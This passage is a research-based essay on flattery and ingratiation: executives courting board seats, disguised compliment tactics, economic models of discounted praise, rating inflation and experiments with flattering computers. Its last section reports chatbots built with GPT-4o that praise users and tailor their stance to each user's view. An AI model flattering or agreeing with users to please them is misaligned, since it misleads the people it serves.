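Senior managers flatter people they will work with for years, whereas the department store never met the people it flattered. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from six studies of American directors and chief executives, published between 2006 and 2017. James Westphal, a professor of business strategy, co-wrote all six, so they support one another less than studies by separate teams would.

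In four of them, the reward is a seat on another company's board. A board oversees the chief executive and can dismiss him. Most members of large American boards are outside directors, who do not work for the company, and many are senior managers elsewhere. When a seat becomes free, the board asks its members for names and listens especially to those who run other companies as chief executives. A vice president who wants a seat therefore depends on his own chief executive for a recommendation, much as the employee depends on his manager for a promotion.

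### Two compliments and a favour

Westphal and Stern (2006), in *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, analysed survey answers from 1,012 senior managers at some of the largest companies in the United States. The managers answered thirteen questions about their behaviour towards their chief executive, such as how often in the past year they had complimented him on his insight into a strategic issue and whether they had done him a personal favour. The researchers then recorded who joined which boards over the next two years. They focused on managers who had no board seat yet, which left 1,478 pairs, each consisting of a manager and a board on which his chief executive sat.

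A manager who gave the chief executive two more compliments in a year than the average manager, challenged him one time fewer and did him one more favour was 64 per cent more likely to join a given board. About 9 per cent of the pairings of a manager with a board ended in an appointment, so a manager who started from that rate would have had a chance of roughly 15 per cent. This behaviour predicted appointments more strongly than anything else the researchers measured.

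Flattering the chief executive made no detectable difference to a manager's chances of a board seat at companies where the chief executive had no connections. This counts against the explanation that charming or able managers both flatter more and get more board seats, because charm or ability should have helped at those companies too. The researchers also asked members of nominating committees, who choose candidates for the board, which managers the chief executive had recommended. Once they took his recommendation into account, flattery no longer had a significant effect of its own, so it probably worked by winning the recommendation. Some chief executives may still have favoured a manager first, with the manager then flattering them more out of gratitude.

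The chief executives had noticed the behaviour. Some of them answered most of the same questions about their managers, and in 416 pairs the two sets of answers agreed closely (0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The results hardly changed when Westphal and Stern used the chief executives' answers instead of the managers', so these chief executives were recommending people whose compliments they remembered.

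The chief executives may have thought the compliments were sincere, and sometimes they would have been right. Four of the thirteen questions measured how rarely a manager disagreed with the chief executive or criticised his strategy, so a manager who thought the strategy was sound would have scored as an ingratiator.

Jones expected flattery to backfire in large amounts. Westphal and Stern looked for this effect and did not find it. They suggest that top managers may know when to stop, or may be skilled enough to flatter heavily without putting people off. Selection probably contributes, since managers who flattered clumsily were less likely to become vice presidents of huge companies, and so less likely to be surveyed. Only 42 per cent of the managers who received the survey replied. They resembled the rest in background and company size, but nobody knows whether they flattered more.

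### Who gains most from flattering

In the 2006 study, flattery worked best for managers without a degree from an elite university, managers outside the exclusive social clubs, women and members of ethnic minorities. By Jones's reasoning, it should have worked worst for them, because they needed it most. Managers from these groups who flattered much more than average were at least as likely to get a board seat as managers who flattered an average amount and had elite social credentials or were white men.

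This doesn't prove that chief executives discounted the needier managers' praise less, because well-connected managers might have received recommendations even without flattery.

A year later, Westphal and Stern (2007), in *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)*, reported nearly the reverse for women and minorities. They surveyed 760 outside directors and followed their further board appointments for two years. Flattering fellow directors helped them win appointments, but it helped women and ethnic minorities less. Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) that women and minorities get less credit for doing good things and more punishment for breaking a board's unwritten rules. A possible reason for the difference between the studies, though only a guess, is that the managers in the earlier one flattered a boss who knew their work, while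 the directors flattered colleagues from other companies, who may have relied more on stereotypes.

This way of choosing directors may also hurt shareholders. The directors who gained the most influence flattered their colleagues and stayed out of controlling management. According to Emerald's *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence*, the researchers think this contributes to boards' failure to prevent bad acquisitions and accounting scandals.

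### Seven ways to disguise a compliment

Stern and Westphal (2010), in *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom*, drew on interviews with 42 directors and earlier research into why people like each other to find out what skilled flatterers do differently. They identified seven tactics that they expected to arouse little suspicion. Mays (2010) lists these tactics in a report for the Kellogg School of Management, and the table illustrates them with the invented employee and his manager.

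| Tactic | How the employee might use it |
| --- | --- |
| Turn the compliment into a request for advice | He asks how she managed to win over such a difficult board |
| Argue before agreeing | He defends the old software for ten minutes, then admits that she has convinced him |
| Praise the target to her friends | He tells her friend in the finance department that her talk was superb |
| Present the compliment as embarrassing | He says she will hate hearing this, but nobody else could have given that talk |
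| Express the target's values first | He speaks up for flexible hours, which she cares about, and praises her a little later |
| Learn the target's opinions from others | He asks her deputy what she thinks of the budget, then offers her the same view as his own |
| Mention a shared affiliation first | He brings up the church they both attend before he praises her plan |

Most of these tactics give the manager an innocent explanation for what she hears. If he asks how she won over the board, she will probably think about her answer and accept the praise as something they both take for granted. If her friend passes on the compliment, he seems never to have meant her to hear it. The shared church works differently, because people tend to judge the motives of their own group more kindly.

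The researchers surveyed 134 chief executives and 765 directors and found that ingratiation led to more board appointments when more of it took these subtle forms. strategy+business' *The Role of Flattery in Boardroom Appointments* reports that an executive raised his chance of an appointment by 68 per cent if, within a year, he gave a director on the nominating committee two compliments in the form of requests for advice and agreed enthusiastically with him twice. That is close to the 64 per cent in the earlier study, but the two figures describe different mixtures of behaviour, so comparing them can't show how much the subtlety added.

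Directors and managers with a background in politics, law or sales, or from an upper-class family, were more sophisticated flatterers and gained more from it. Stern's explanation, in Mays, is that lawyers, politicians and salespeople routinely flatter and agree with people at work, and that people in upper-class social circles are expected to do much the same. If he is right, people can learn the skill. In an Entrepreneur interview about gaining influence at work, Liu says that someone who deals repeatedly with the same person starts to see which kinds of ingratiation work on them.

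### The flatterer who argues

Arguing before agreeing is the cleverest of the seven tactics because ten minutes of resistance make the employee look willing to oppose his manager when she is wrong. Without that willingness, she would learn nothing from his support.

The Greek writer Plutarch described this kind of flatterer about 1,900 years ago in his essay *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*. He thought the most dangerous flatterers learn to imitate frankness, because people take it as the mark of a friend. They scold a man for trivial faults and pass over the serious ones. One such flatterer, he writes, stood up in the Roman Senate, declared that free men ought to speak openly, and accused the emperor Tiberius of neglecting his health by working too hard for the public good.

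Plutarch also proposed a test: change your opinion and see whether the other person changes theirs to match. The employee who argues before giving in would pass for a while, since he would object each time. His manager would do better to track how the arguments end. If she has won every one for two years, either she is nearly always right or his objections were never serious.

Stern and Westphal based their claim that subtle tactics arouse less suspicion on theory. Darren Treadway and colleagues had looked at suspicion more directly in 2007, by comparing how much ingratiation employees used with how much their supervisors noticed. Supervisors noticed less of it from employees with high political skill, meaning the ability to read people at work and use that understanding to influence them. Supervisors who noticed it rated the employee as less cooperative and helpful towards other people.

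The limit Jones described, then, seems to apply to clumsy flatterers much as he expected, but skilled flatterers escape it because their supervisors don't notice the flattery.

### Flatterers who come to mean it

A flatterer can also avoid suspicion by working on his own feelings before he flatters someone. Westphal and Guy Shani studied this in *Psyched-up to Suck-up*, a paper on the difficulty of flattering high-status people. Their participants were 278 directors of large American companies. Each was due to have at least one meeting with a director who had a say in appointments to another company's board, during the six months before that board met to choose its nominees.

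Before these meetings, the researchers asked participants how much they had been thinking about what they shared with the other director and how much about their differences. Afterward, they asked how much the participants had complimented him, smiled and laughed. Directors about to meet someone of higher status tended to focus on what they had in common and avoid thinking about their differences. Fradera gives the example of a black woman who is about to meet a much older white man and reflects that they both spent years in the same industry.

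The participants' liking and admiration for the other director rose sharply just before the meeting, and their compliments worked better the more they had dwelt on what they shared. Fradera reports that those who dwelt on it most were nearly three times more likely to get a recommendation than those who did so an average amount. Thinking about shared traits helped most when the two directors had little in common.

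The higher-status directors also found these participants likeable. The University of Michigan takes this as a sign that the directors never felt the conversations were insincere, but people can like someone whose flattery they have recognised, as the participants in the experiment with the on-screen face did. The evidence that the flattery worked (the recommendations) is therefore stronger than the evidence that nobody noticed it (the likeability ratings).

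Flattery is harder to detect when the speaker has talked himself into admiring the other person, because he has much less to fake. An insincere flatterer has to invent something to admire, say it warmly, match his expression to his words and later remember what he claimed to think. A forced smile or a moment's hesitation may give him away.

The employee doesn't have to believe all of his praise either. Suppose he really admires how his manager handles hostile questions. He can praise that in detail and with feeling, and she will probably hear the same warmth when he praises her plan for the new software, which he still thinks is a mistake.

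She may learn very little even from praise he fully believes, if he would have come to admire anyone who controlled the promotion. A perfect lie detector would not help her, because he isn't lying. Discounting all praise from candidates for promotion would still help, but she would then have to distrust a man who plainly means what he says, and most people would find that harder than distrusting someone who is obviously pretending.

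The surveys can't show whether the directors did this on purpose. A director who looks for common ground out of habit might honestly deny having any strategy. Directors who find it easy to like people may also get more recommendations for that reason, whatever they think about beforehand.

### What flattery does to the chief executive

Flattery can do harm long after the flatterer has gained a board seat. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set Up for a Fall*, followed 451 chief executives of American companies from 2001. They also surveyed 3,135 people in a position to flatter these executives, asking how many times in the past year they had, for example, complimented the chief executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his insight. This measures flattery better than the 2006 study did, because the question covers exaggeration.

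The researchers counted a chief executive as overconfident to the extent that he rated his own strategic judgement and leadership more highly than his peers did. Their results form a chain:

- Chief executives of higher status than the people around them received more flattery.
- Those who received more flattery were more overconfident.
- The overconfident ones were less likely to change strategy when their companies performed badly.

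Further analysis suggested that the poor performance then tended to persist and that the chief executive became more likely to lose his job. The first link supports half of the ingratiator's dilemma, that people flatter more when they have more to gain. The second link should not have appeared if suspicion had cancelled the effect of the flattery.

Overconfident chief executives may also attract flatterers, or make it risky not to flatter them. The researchers repeated their surveys each year, which helps to establish whether the flattery or the overconfidence came first, but they could not control which chief executives were flattered.

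Targets of flattery are generally less suspicious of it than bystanders are, and Park and colleagues give further reasons why even experienced executives would believe it. People search their memories for past successes that confirm the praise, and they take repetition as a sign of truth. A chief executive who hears from ten people that his strategy is brilliant is likely to conclude that nearly everyone thinks so. But if all ten want something from him, their agreement may be hardly better evidence than one compliment.

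Only a small share of the people who might have flattered the chief executive were his own subordinates. Most were directors, or managers at other companies, whose dependence on him was less obvious. Discounting everything his own staff said would not have protected him from most of the flattery.

Much of the flattery was also hard to call false. One manager told the researchers that he had praised a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period. The manager did not mention that industry conditions were improving at the time, which could have been the main reason for the recovery.

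If flattery does help to bring about chief executives' dismissals, then it is limited in a different way from the one Jones described. When a chief executive loses his position, most of the people who flattered him no longer have a reason to. But this takes years, and by then the flatterers may already have their board seats. In an interview with the Kellogg School (2012), Stern advised executives to consult people outside their usual circle as well.

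### What flattery does to the flatterer

Flattering a superior also seems to change how the flatterer feels about them. *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife* (Keeves, Westphal and McDonald, 2017) surveyed chief executives, their top managers and journalists. The data covered 3,895 pairs of chief executives and managers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. Managers who flattered and agreed with their chief executive more were more likely to resent the executive, and more resentful managers tended to make more negative comments about the executive to journalists. The link between flattery and resentment was stronger when the chief executive was a woman or belonged to a racial minority.

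In the Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned*, Westphal told a reporter that people find it demeaning to ingratiate themselves and then blame the person they flatter. On LSE's business blog, the researchers add that flattery involves some pretence, amounts to admitting dependence on the boss, and conflicts with the wish to succeed through talent and hard work. Directors who have talked themselves into admiring someone may escape the discomfort of pretending, though they still depend on that person. If so, skill makes flattery less uncomfortable for the flatterer as well as harder to detect.

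Here too, the resentment may come before the flattery, since a manager who already resents his boss has a good reason to hide it behind compliments. Either way, the chief executive would struggle to find out, because journalists usually withhold the names of such sources and he has little reason to suspect managers who praise him to his face.

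## A model of an audience that expects flattery

A manager who has worked with ambitious people for years knows roughly how much they exaggerate and can allow for it. If all managers did so, flattery and suspicion might settle into an equilibrium, where neither the flatterer nor the audience gains by changing behaviour, given what the other does. Such an equilibrium could stop flattery from giving people false beliefs, or it could limit how much people flatter. The two small models below show that it can do one without the other. Both use invented numbers for illustration.

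### An audience that subtracts

The employee's true opinion of his manager's talk is q, and he adds an amount of flattery, f, so his praise is q + f. The manager hears only the total. She expects someone in his position to add f\* of flattery, so she subtracts f\* and concludes that his opinion is q + f − f\*.

He gains b for each unit of praise she believes, so b is large if he depends on her heavily. Flattery also costs him effort and self-respect, and the cost rises faster the more he exaggerates. The model sets it at c times f squared, divided by 2. His payoff is:

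b(q + f − f\*) − cf²/2

He can't change his true opinion or what she already expects, so he chooses only f. A little more flattery gains him b per unit and loses him cf per unit. He keeps adding flattery until the two are equal, at f = b/c. A manager who understands his position can work this out, so she expects b/c and subtracts it, which leaves her believing q, his true opinion.

If b is 6, c is 2 and his true opinion is 5, he flatters by 3 and says 8. She subtracts 3 and correctly concludes that his opinion is 5. He incurs a penalty of 9 for the flattery without deceiving her.

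He still does better by exaggerating. If he honestly said 5, she would take off 3 as usual and conclude that he thought the talk was a 2. He would avoid the penalty of 9 for exaggerating but lose 18 because she would believe he liked the talk less. Both of them might prefer to speak plainly, but he can't bring that about alone, because she would take his honesty as disapproval.

The logic comes from the economist Bengt Holmström's career-concerns model, in which people work hard early in their careers to look talented. Employers know this and allow for the extra effort when they judge talent. The effort therefore doesn't mislead employers, but anyone who worked less would look less talented than they are.

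The model also reproduces the ingratiator's dilemma. If the employee's dependence doubles, so that b is 12, he flatters by 6 and she subtracts 6. He flatters twice as much as before, which is four times as burdensome for him, but her suspicion cancels everything he hoped to gain and she still concludes 5.

All this requires the manager to know how much the employee has to gain and how easily flattery comes to him. If she hasn't heard about the promotion and expects 1 unit of flattery instead of 3, she overestimates his opinion of her by 2. She can also misjudge individuals even when she is right on average. Suppose half her staff flatter by 4 units, the more scrupulous half flatter by 2, and she subtracts 3 from everyone's praise. She then overestimates the first group's opinion of her by 1 and underestimates the second group's by 1.

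### When some listeners are naive

Now suppose that some managers believe whatever they hear, and the employee can't tell which kind he has. One more unit of praise still raises either kind of manager's belief by one unit, so the employee still flatters by b/c. The sceptical managers are still not deceived, but the naive ones overestimate his opinion by 3 units.

Flattery lowers the flatterer's payoff by 9, whichever kind of manager hears it. Compared with a world in which nobody flattered or expected flattery, it also gains him 18 with a naive manager and nothing with a sceptical one, so he comes out ahead only if more than half of managers are naive. If fewer than half are, flatterers as a group lose by flattering, but each would lose more by stopping alone.

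The same arithmetic can describe a single person who discounts only part of a compliment. The readers of the department store's leaflet saw through its flattery but still responded to it, so in the model's terms they were partly naive.

### Suspicion that grows with the flattery

The second model replaces cost with suspicion as the limit on flattery. The flatterer's gain is f(1 − f/10), where f is the amount of flattery and 1 − f/10 is the share that still works. Each extra unit makes the audience more suspicious and lowers that share by 10 percentage points. A skilled flatterer arouses half as much suspicion per unit, so his gain is f(1 − f/20).

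| Amount of flattery | Gain for the ordinary flatterer | Gain for the skilled flatterer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | −7.5 | 3.75 |

The ordinary flatterer does best at 5 units, with a gain of 2.5. Beyond that, each extra unit loses him more through suspicion than it adds. The skilled flatterer does best at 10 units, with a gain of 5, while the ordinary flatterer would gain nothing at that level. For both, the gain rises and then falls, as Jones expected, but the peak comes at a higher amount for the skilled flatterer. If suspicion fell to a tenth of its original strength, the best amount would be 50 units and the gain 25.

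When each flatterer uses the amount of flattery that works best for them, suspicion cancels exactly half of its effect. That fraction is the same for clumsy and brilliant flatterers, but the remaining effect is much larger for a brilliant one. A manager who notices that she discounts half of what an employee tells her may therefore be less protected than she feels.

The second model limits flattery, but the flattery that remains still influences the audience. In the first model nobody is deceived, even though the amount of flattery stays well above zero. The second model is also less complete, because its audience reacts to flattery by a fixed rule and never learns that it is dealing with an expert. A manager who did learn this could start subtracting more for flattery, as the audience does in the first model. Supervisors of politically skilled employees noticed less of the employees' flattery,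 so they may never have had the chance to learn this.

### When praise costs nothing

In the first model, flattery grows without limit as its cost approaches zero. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) modelled communication when talk is free, which economists call cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and wants the receiver to act as if the truth were somewhat higher than it is. The receiver knows about this bias. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) summarises the result: the sender can convey only a range that contains the truth, so some information is always lost, but the receiver is still right on average.

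For example, suppose a talk is equally likely to deserve any score from 0 to 100, and a colleague wants the manager to think it was 10 points better than it was. If she believed exact scores, he would add 10. She would learn to subtract 10, he would then add 20, and the numbers would lose their meaning. But he can credibly choose between two vague remarks, "it needs work" for talks below 30 and "it was good" for talks above 30. She then guesses 15 or 65, the middle of each range. When the talk deserves exactly 30, he wants her to think 40, which is equally far from both guesses. When it deserves less, the score he wants her to believe is closer to 15, and when it deserves more, it is closer to 65, so he gains nothing by choosing the wrong remark.

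With a bias of 25 points or more, even these two remarks stop being informative. The employee's position is even worse if he wants her to think he admires her as much as possible, whatever he really thinks. He would then always choose the warmest words available, so she would learn nothing from them.

### Inflated language and credulous listeners

Crawford and Sobel's result doesn't explain why praise is so often exaggerated, because their model has no penalty for lying and messages mean whatever people take them to mean. Kartik and colleagues add either a penalty for lying or some chance that listeners are naive. With either change, the sender consistently overstates the truth, but a sophisticated listener can still work it out exactly.

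With a cost of lying, the exaggeration in their worked example approaches the sender's bias divided by the strength of that cost, which has the same form as b/c. With naive listeners, exaggeration surprisingly grows as those listeners become rarer. Suppose a financial analyst wants investors' average estimate of a share price to be £1 above the truth. If half of investors believe her literally and the rest see through her, she must exaggerate by £2. If only a tenth believe her, she must exaggerate by £10, and each investor who believes her is misled by the full £10.

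The employee's flattery did not depend on the number of naive managers, because he wanted to get as much praise believed as he could. The analyst aims at a particular average and has to reach it through fewer and fewer people. A company that flatters millions of readers in its advertisements could resemble either one.

Credulous listeners can help sophisticated ones. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found that the sender communicates more precise information when the receiver might be naive than when everyone is fully strategic. A naive listener may overreact, which gives the sender a reason to limit her exaggeration.

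This benefit can disappear if the sender can make the listener more credulous. The working paper *Cheap Talk and Advertising with Naive Receivers* (Zhou, 2022) models a sender who can pay to make the receiver more likely to take a message literally. Full honesty is still possible, in effect, if the receiver can see how much the sender has spent on this, but no equilibrium reveals the whole truth if the spending is hidden. Skilled flattery is closer to the hidden case, since part of the skill is hiding from the manager how much effort went into winning her over.

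### Why an honest boss gets yes men

In the models so far, someone wants to mislead. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), an employee agrees with his boss even though she wants the truth and takes no pleasure in being agreed with. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the set-up. The boss needs to estimate some quantity. She has a rough estimate of her own, and the employee can get a better one by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the right answer, she can judge his work only by how close his answer is to hers.

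Suppose a manager asks an employee how long new software will take to install. She guesses six months, but his research points to ten. If he suspects what she thinks and his bonus depends on her judgement, he has a reason to report eight. She has paid for independent research but gets an answer biased towards her own guess. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that employees stay honest, and that the pressure to conform leads to more centralised decisions.

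Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a firm need not choose between effort and honesty, because a suitably designed contract can secure both. Such a contract would need to reward truthful reports as well as hard work, and a reward for truthfulness is easier to specify when the report concerns an installation date than when it is an opinion of the manager's talk.

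### When suspicion silences honest praise

Suspicion can also make an honest adviser lie. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker thinks the adviser may be biased towards one option. Recommending that option would make the adviser look biased, so she has a reason to recommend the other even when she knows it is worse. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

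An adviser can care that much about her reputation without being vain. When Morris repeats the game, she protects it only because she wants people to listen to her honest advice later. By the same reasoning, an employee who truly admires his manager's plan may argue against it for show, as Plutarch's frank flatterer does, so that she will trust him next time. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) describes circumstances in which unbiased experts take the unpopular side for the sake of their reputation.

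These four published models rest on different assumptions:

| Model | Do the parties meet again? | Does it cost anything to mislead? | Does the truth come out later? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crawford and Sobel | No | No | No |
| Prendergast | No | Only through pay tied to the boss's opinion | No |
| Morris | Yes | Only through reputation | Yes, after each decision |
| Kartik and colleagues | No | Yes, through a cost of lying or the reactions of naive listeners | Only where penalties for lying depend on audits |

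Repeated interaction does not guarantee honesty. Kartik and colleagues mention another model by Sobel in which an adviser with opposed interests tells the truth for a while to build credibility, then exploits it near the end. Some kinds of checking do not help either. Andrea Prat studied experts concerned about their careers and found that letting an employer observe their actions can make them conform, while information about the consequences does not have this drawback. A manager might therefore learn more by recording how her employee's predictions turned out than by watching how he behaves in meetings.

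### Paying people who agree

Stéphane Robin, Agnieszka Rusinowska and Marie Claire Villeval tested whether people discount agreement they have reason to expect. For *Ingratiation: Experimental Evidence* (2014), they recruited 500 students in Lyon, who first rated a painting, a piece of reggae music, a carbon tax and the regularisation of illegal immigrants on a scale from 1 to 100. In each round, three players answered quiz questions, and a fourth, the judge, gave one of them about 56 cents and the other two about 28 cents each. The judge received a fixed payment and could look at the players' quiz scores and their opinions on one topic.

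In one version, the judge saw the players' original opinions. In another, the players learned the judge's opinion and could privately change their own before the judge saw it. The judge knew that they could do this but not who had done it. In this version, players whose view differed from the judge's moved closer to it 57 per cent of the time. They did so 32 per cent of the time when the money was assigned at random, so players made many of these changes to try to win the larger payment.

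The judges only partly discounted the agreement. Having the closest opinion rather than the second closest raised a player's chance of the larger payment by 22.5 percentage points when opinions were fixed, and by 9.7 points when players could change them. The judges could not detect the ingratiators, so they gave less weight to everyone's agreement, including that of players who had agreed all along. Under the first model, they would have allowed for the average shift, which could still leave agreement with some value. The remaining reward was enough to keep ingratiation going through all the rounds.

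Robin and colleagues could estimate the preferences of 71 judges. Of these, 35 rewarded agreement, including 11 who gave no weight to quiz scores. Paying judges according to the players' quiz results made them favour the best performers more, but did not significantly reduce how much they rewarded agreement.

The researchers also charged some players about 6 cents to change an opinion. The fee cut the proportion who moved closer to the judge from 57 to 30 per cent, which fits the idea that people flatter less when it costs more. But it also cut the proportion from 32 to 4 per cent in the random version, where players could not earn anything by agreeing. The gap between the two versions, a rough measure of strategic agreement, stayed at about 25 percentage points, so the fee seems mainly to have removed conformity that had no purpose.

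Many of those who paid probably lost money, because an extra 9.7 per cent chance of winning another 28 cents is worth less than 3 cents, about half the fee. They may have overestimated how much the judges cared about agreement, which would also help flattery persist even when the audience discounts it.

Robin and colleagues reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody could build a reputation or return a favour. Judges also saw a number rather than hearing a compliment. The experiment therefore shows how people discount expected agreement when it comes without the charm and shared history that a real employee has.

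### When everyone gets five stars

Online ratings show that praise can inflate over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market in which employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. The share of jobs that earned a perfect score rose from 33 to 85 per cent in six years. Average scores also rose in four other online marketplaces.

The freelancers might have improved, so the researchers compared the stars with other signs of satisfaction. They trained a program on early reviews to predict stars from the written comments. By 2016 the program predicted an average of 4.25 stars, but employers were giving 4.86. The researchers attribute more than half of the rise to lower standards. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

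Employers were also franker in private. For ten months the platform asked them for a second rating that it did not publish. Of those who privately said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4 per cent publicly gave four stars or more. The platform then began to publish the private scores, averaged in batches so that freelancers could not tell who gave which score. The scores immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Since the freelancers could not easily retaliate, Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers did not want to harm someone's prospects.

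That motive is kindness rather than ingratiation, but it leads to the same trap as in the first model. Once most people give five stars, readers take four as a complaint, so an employer who was quite satisfied has to give five to avoid sounding displeased.

In a simple model by Filippas and colleagues, an employer rates a freelancer either good or bad. A bad rating harms the freelancer, and the employer bears a share of that harm. He gives a false good rating if his share outweighs the satisfaction of telling the truth. As more employers lie, good ratings mean less and the freelancer loses less by not having one. In the researchers' example, where a successful job is worth 1, this loss falls from 0.36 when every employer is honest to 0.18 when every employer lies. Discounting therefore halves the harm that an employer can spare the freelancer by lying, but doesn't eliminate it.

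Unlike spoken praise, star ratings have a maximum. The employee can always find a stronger word, so his manager can keep discounting his praise and still work out his opinion. But if good freelancers already get five stars, an employer can't give an outstanding one six, and readers can't tell them apart. Kartik found the same pattern in a theoretical model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. The sender nearly always overstates, and some of the best cases share the highest messages.

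Inflated ratings can still be informative when there are enough of them. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to data from eBay and estimated that after 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type more than 95 per cent of the time, despite biased ratings. Those ratings come from many buyers with separate experiences of the seller. A manager would learn much less from 25 compliments by one employee who wants a promotion.

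## Praise and agreement from a machine: experiments of 1997 and 2026

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether people respond to a machine's flattery as they do to a person's. They used a computer that gave out compliments at random without judging anything, whereas an employee who praises his manager's talk has at least heard it.

### A computer that praised at random

Chiasson (2004) describes the procedure in a thesis on how children and adults respond to computers. Each of the 41 participants thought of an animal, and the computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. It usually guessed wrong, and then asked the player to suggest a question that would help next time. After twelve rounds, the players rated the game, the computer and themselves.

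One group got no comment on their suggestions, only a prompt to start the next round, while everyone else got praise. The researchers told the sincere-praise group that the computer compared each suggestion with those of hundreds of other players. They told the flattery group that its feedback was random and unrelated to what they typed.

The flattery group therefore knew that the compliments were empty. Compared with players who got no praise, they still felt better, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the game more and liked the computer more. Their answers resembled those of the sincere-praise group. This result conflicts with Jones and Wortman's reasoning that a target who thinks a speaker compliments everyone should like him about as much as before.

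With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between sincere and empty praise. It is good evidence that empty praise works better than silence, but people may still discount empty praise to some degree.

The research also covered criticism, according to Chiasson's summary. Players who believed the criticism was random dismissed it, while those who believed they had earned it felt worse. People apparently used their knowledge that feedback was random to reject criticism, but ignored that knowledge when they were praised. This fits the idea that targets accept flattery because it is pleasant.

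### Liking the computer and doubting its answers

Later experiments found weaker and less consistent effects. Chiasson repeated the comparison between praise and neutral feedback, without telling anyone that the praise was random. Adults who heard praise thought better of the computer, of its feedback and of themselves, but not of their own performance. Children gave high ratings whatever the computer said, so praise could hardly raise them. Chiasson and Gutwin (2005) reported this experiment and another about teamwork, and concluded that a computer's social behaviour influenced adults "in only a few cases".

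Experience with computers doesn't seem to protect people much from a computer's flattery. Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, describe an earlier study in which flattery worked on experienced computer users but not on inexperienced ones. The experienced users tended to believe the computer was telling the truth, felt better and judged its performance more favourably. Most people in an informal survey had expected the opposite.

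In Eun-Ju Lee's *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (2008), participants played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give incorrect answers. Flattery improved only women's opinion of the computer, and only when the computer used text and a cartoon character rather than a synthetic voice. Flattery also made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions.

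*What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (Lee, 2010) reports a second set of experiments with the same split. Participants found the flattering computer more socially attractive than a neutral one, but they doubted its claims more and dismissed its answers more often. When they did a second task at the same time, the extra doubt disappeared. Campbell and Kirmani's busy shoppers were likewise slow to suspect a salesperson whose motive wasn't obvious.

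The department store's leaflet drew in readers who distrusted it, whereas Lee's participants liked the flattering computer more but followed it less. This is probably because a store that praises everybody can still sell good clothes, while a computer that praises every answer gives people reason to doubt its own answers. In the animal game, it did not matter whether the computer was a good judge.

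### Whether a machine seems to want anything

Lee's participants could distrust the computer without thinking that it had a motive, just as people can distrust a thermometer that always reads 20 degrees. Jones's dilemma requires the person being flattered to suspect a motive as well.

The marketing researchers Aaron Garvey, TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek reported in 2023 that people see AI as lacking selfish intentions. When they compared human and AI sales agents, customers responded better to a disappointing offer from an AI because they were less inclined to think it was greedy. Customers preferred to get a generous offer from a human, since they gave the AI less credit for kindness.

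If the same goes for compliments, a chatbot's user would be less likely to think that it is trying to manipulate him or being kind. The main explanations left are that it says this to everyone or that it means it, and neither makes him like the chatbot less.

The company behind the chatbot does have a motive, but people may not think of it unprompted. Chiasson describes an experiment by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass in which participants completed two computer tutorials. The researchers asked half of them to think about the programmers and the other half to think about the computer. Those who thought about the programmers found the tutorials less friendly and less effective. Reeves and Nass took this to mean that people treat the machine as the source and have to make an effort to think of anyone behind it. But those programmers weren't selling subscriptions, and chatbot users who pay a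 monthly bill get regular reminders of the company.

Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from people, but they compared their results with earlier psychology research, not with a human flatterer in the same game. Two direct comparisons found differences. Shechtman and Horowitz found in *Media Inequality in Conversation* that people behave differently when they think they are talking to a person rather than a program. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, ran mock job interviews that differed only in whether the interviewer was labeled human or computer. The label changed how participants responded to the interviewer, but not their impressions of it or the emotions they reported. Asking users what they think of a chatbot may therefore miss differences in how they treat it.

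### Separating praise from agreement

Chatbots can compliment people and take their side in an argument, whereas a guessing game from 1997 could only compliment them. Sun and Wang (2026) tested the two separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They made four chatbots with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 224 American adults each discussed driverless cars with one of them for an average of just under six minutes. They chose driverless cars because opinion was almost evenly divided, with 45 per cent of a test sample in favour and 40 per cent against.

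All four chatbots opened with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's view. Two of them then adapted their stance, giving enthusiasts only the benefits and sceptics only the risks. The other two kept presenting both sides. One chatbot in each pair was warm and full of praise, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other was neutral and professional.

Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed that the responses felt artificial, that the messages seemed insincere, and that the chatbot was pretending just to please its users. The more they disagreed, the higher the chatbot's authenticity score, on a scale from 1 to 7.

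| Tone | Adapted to the user's view | Presented both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the praising chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more so. This interaction between praise and agreement was statistically significant (p = 0.033) but small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in perceived authenticity that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

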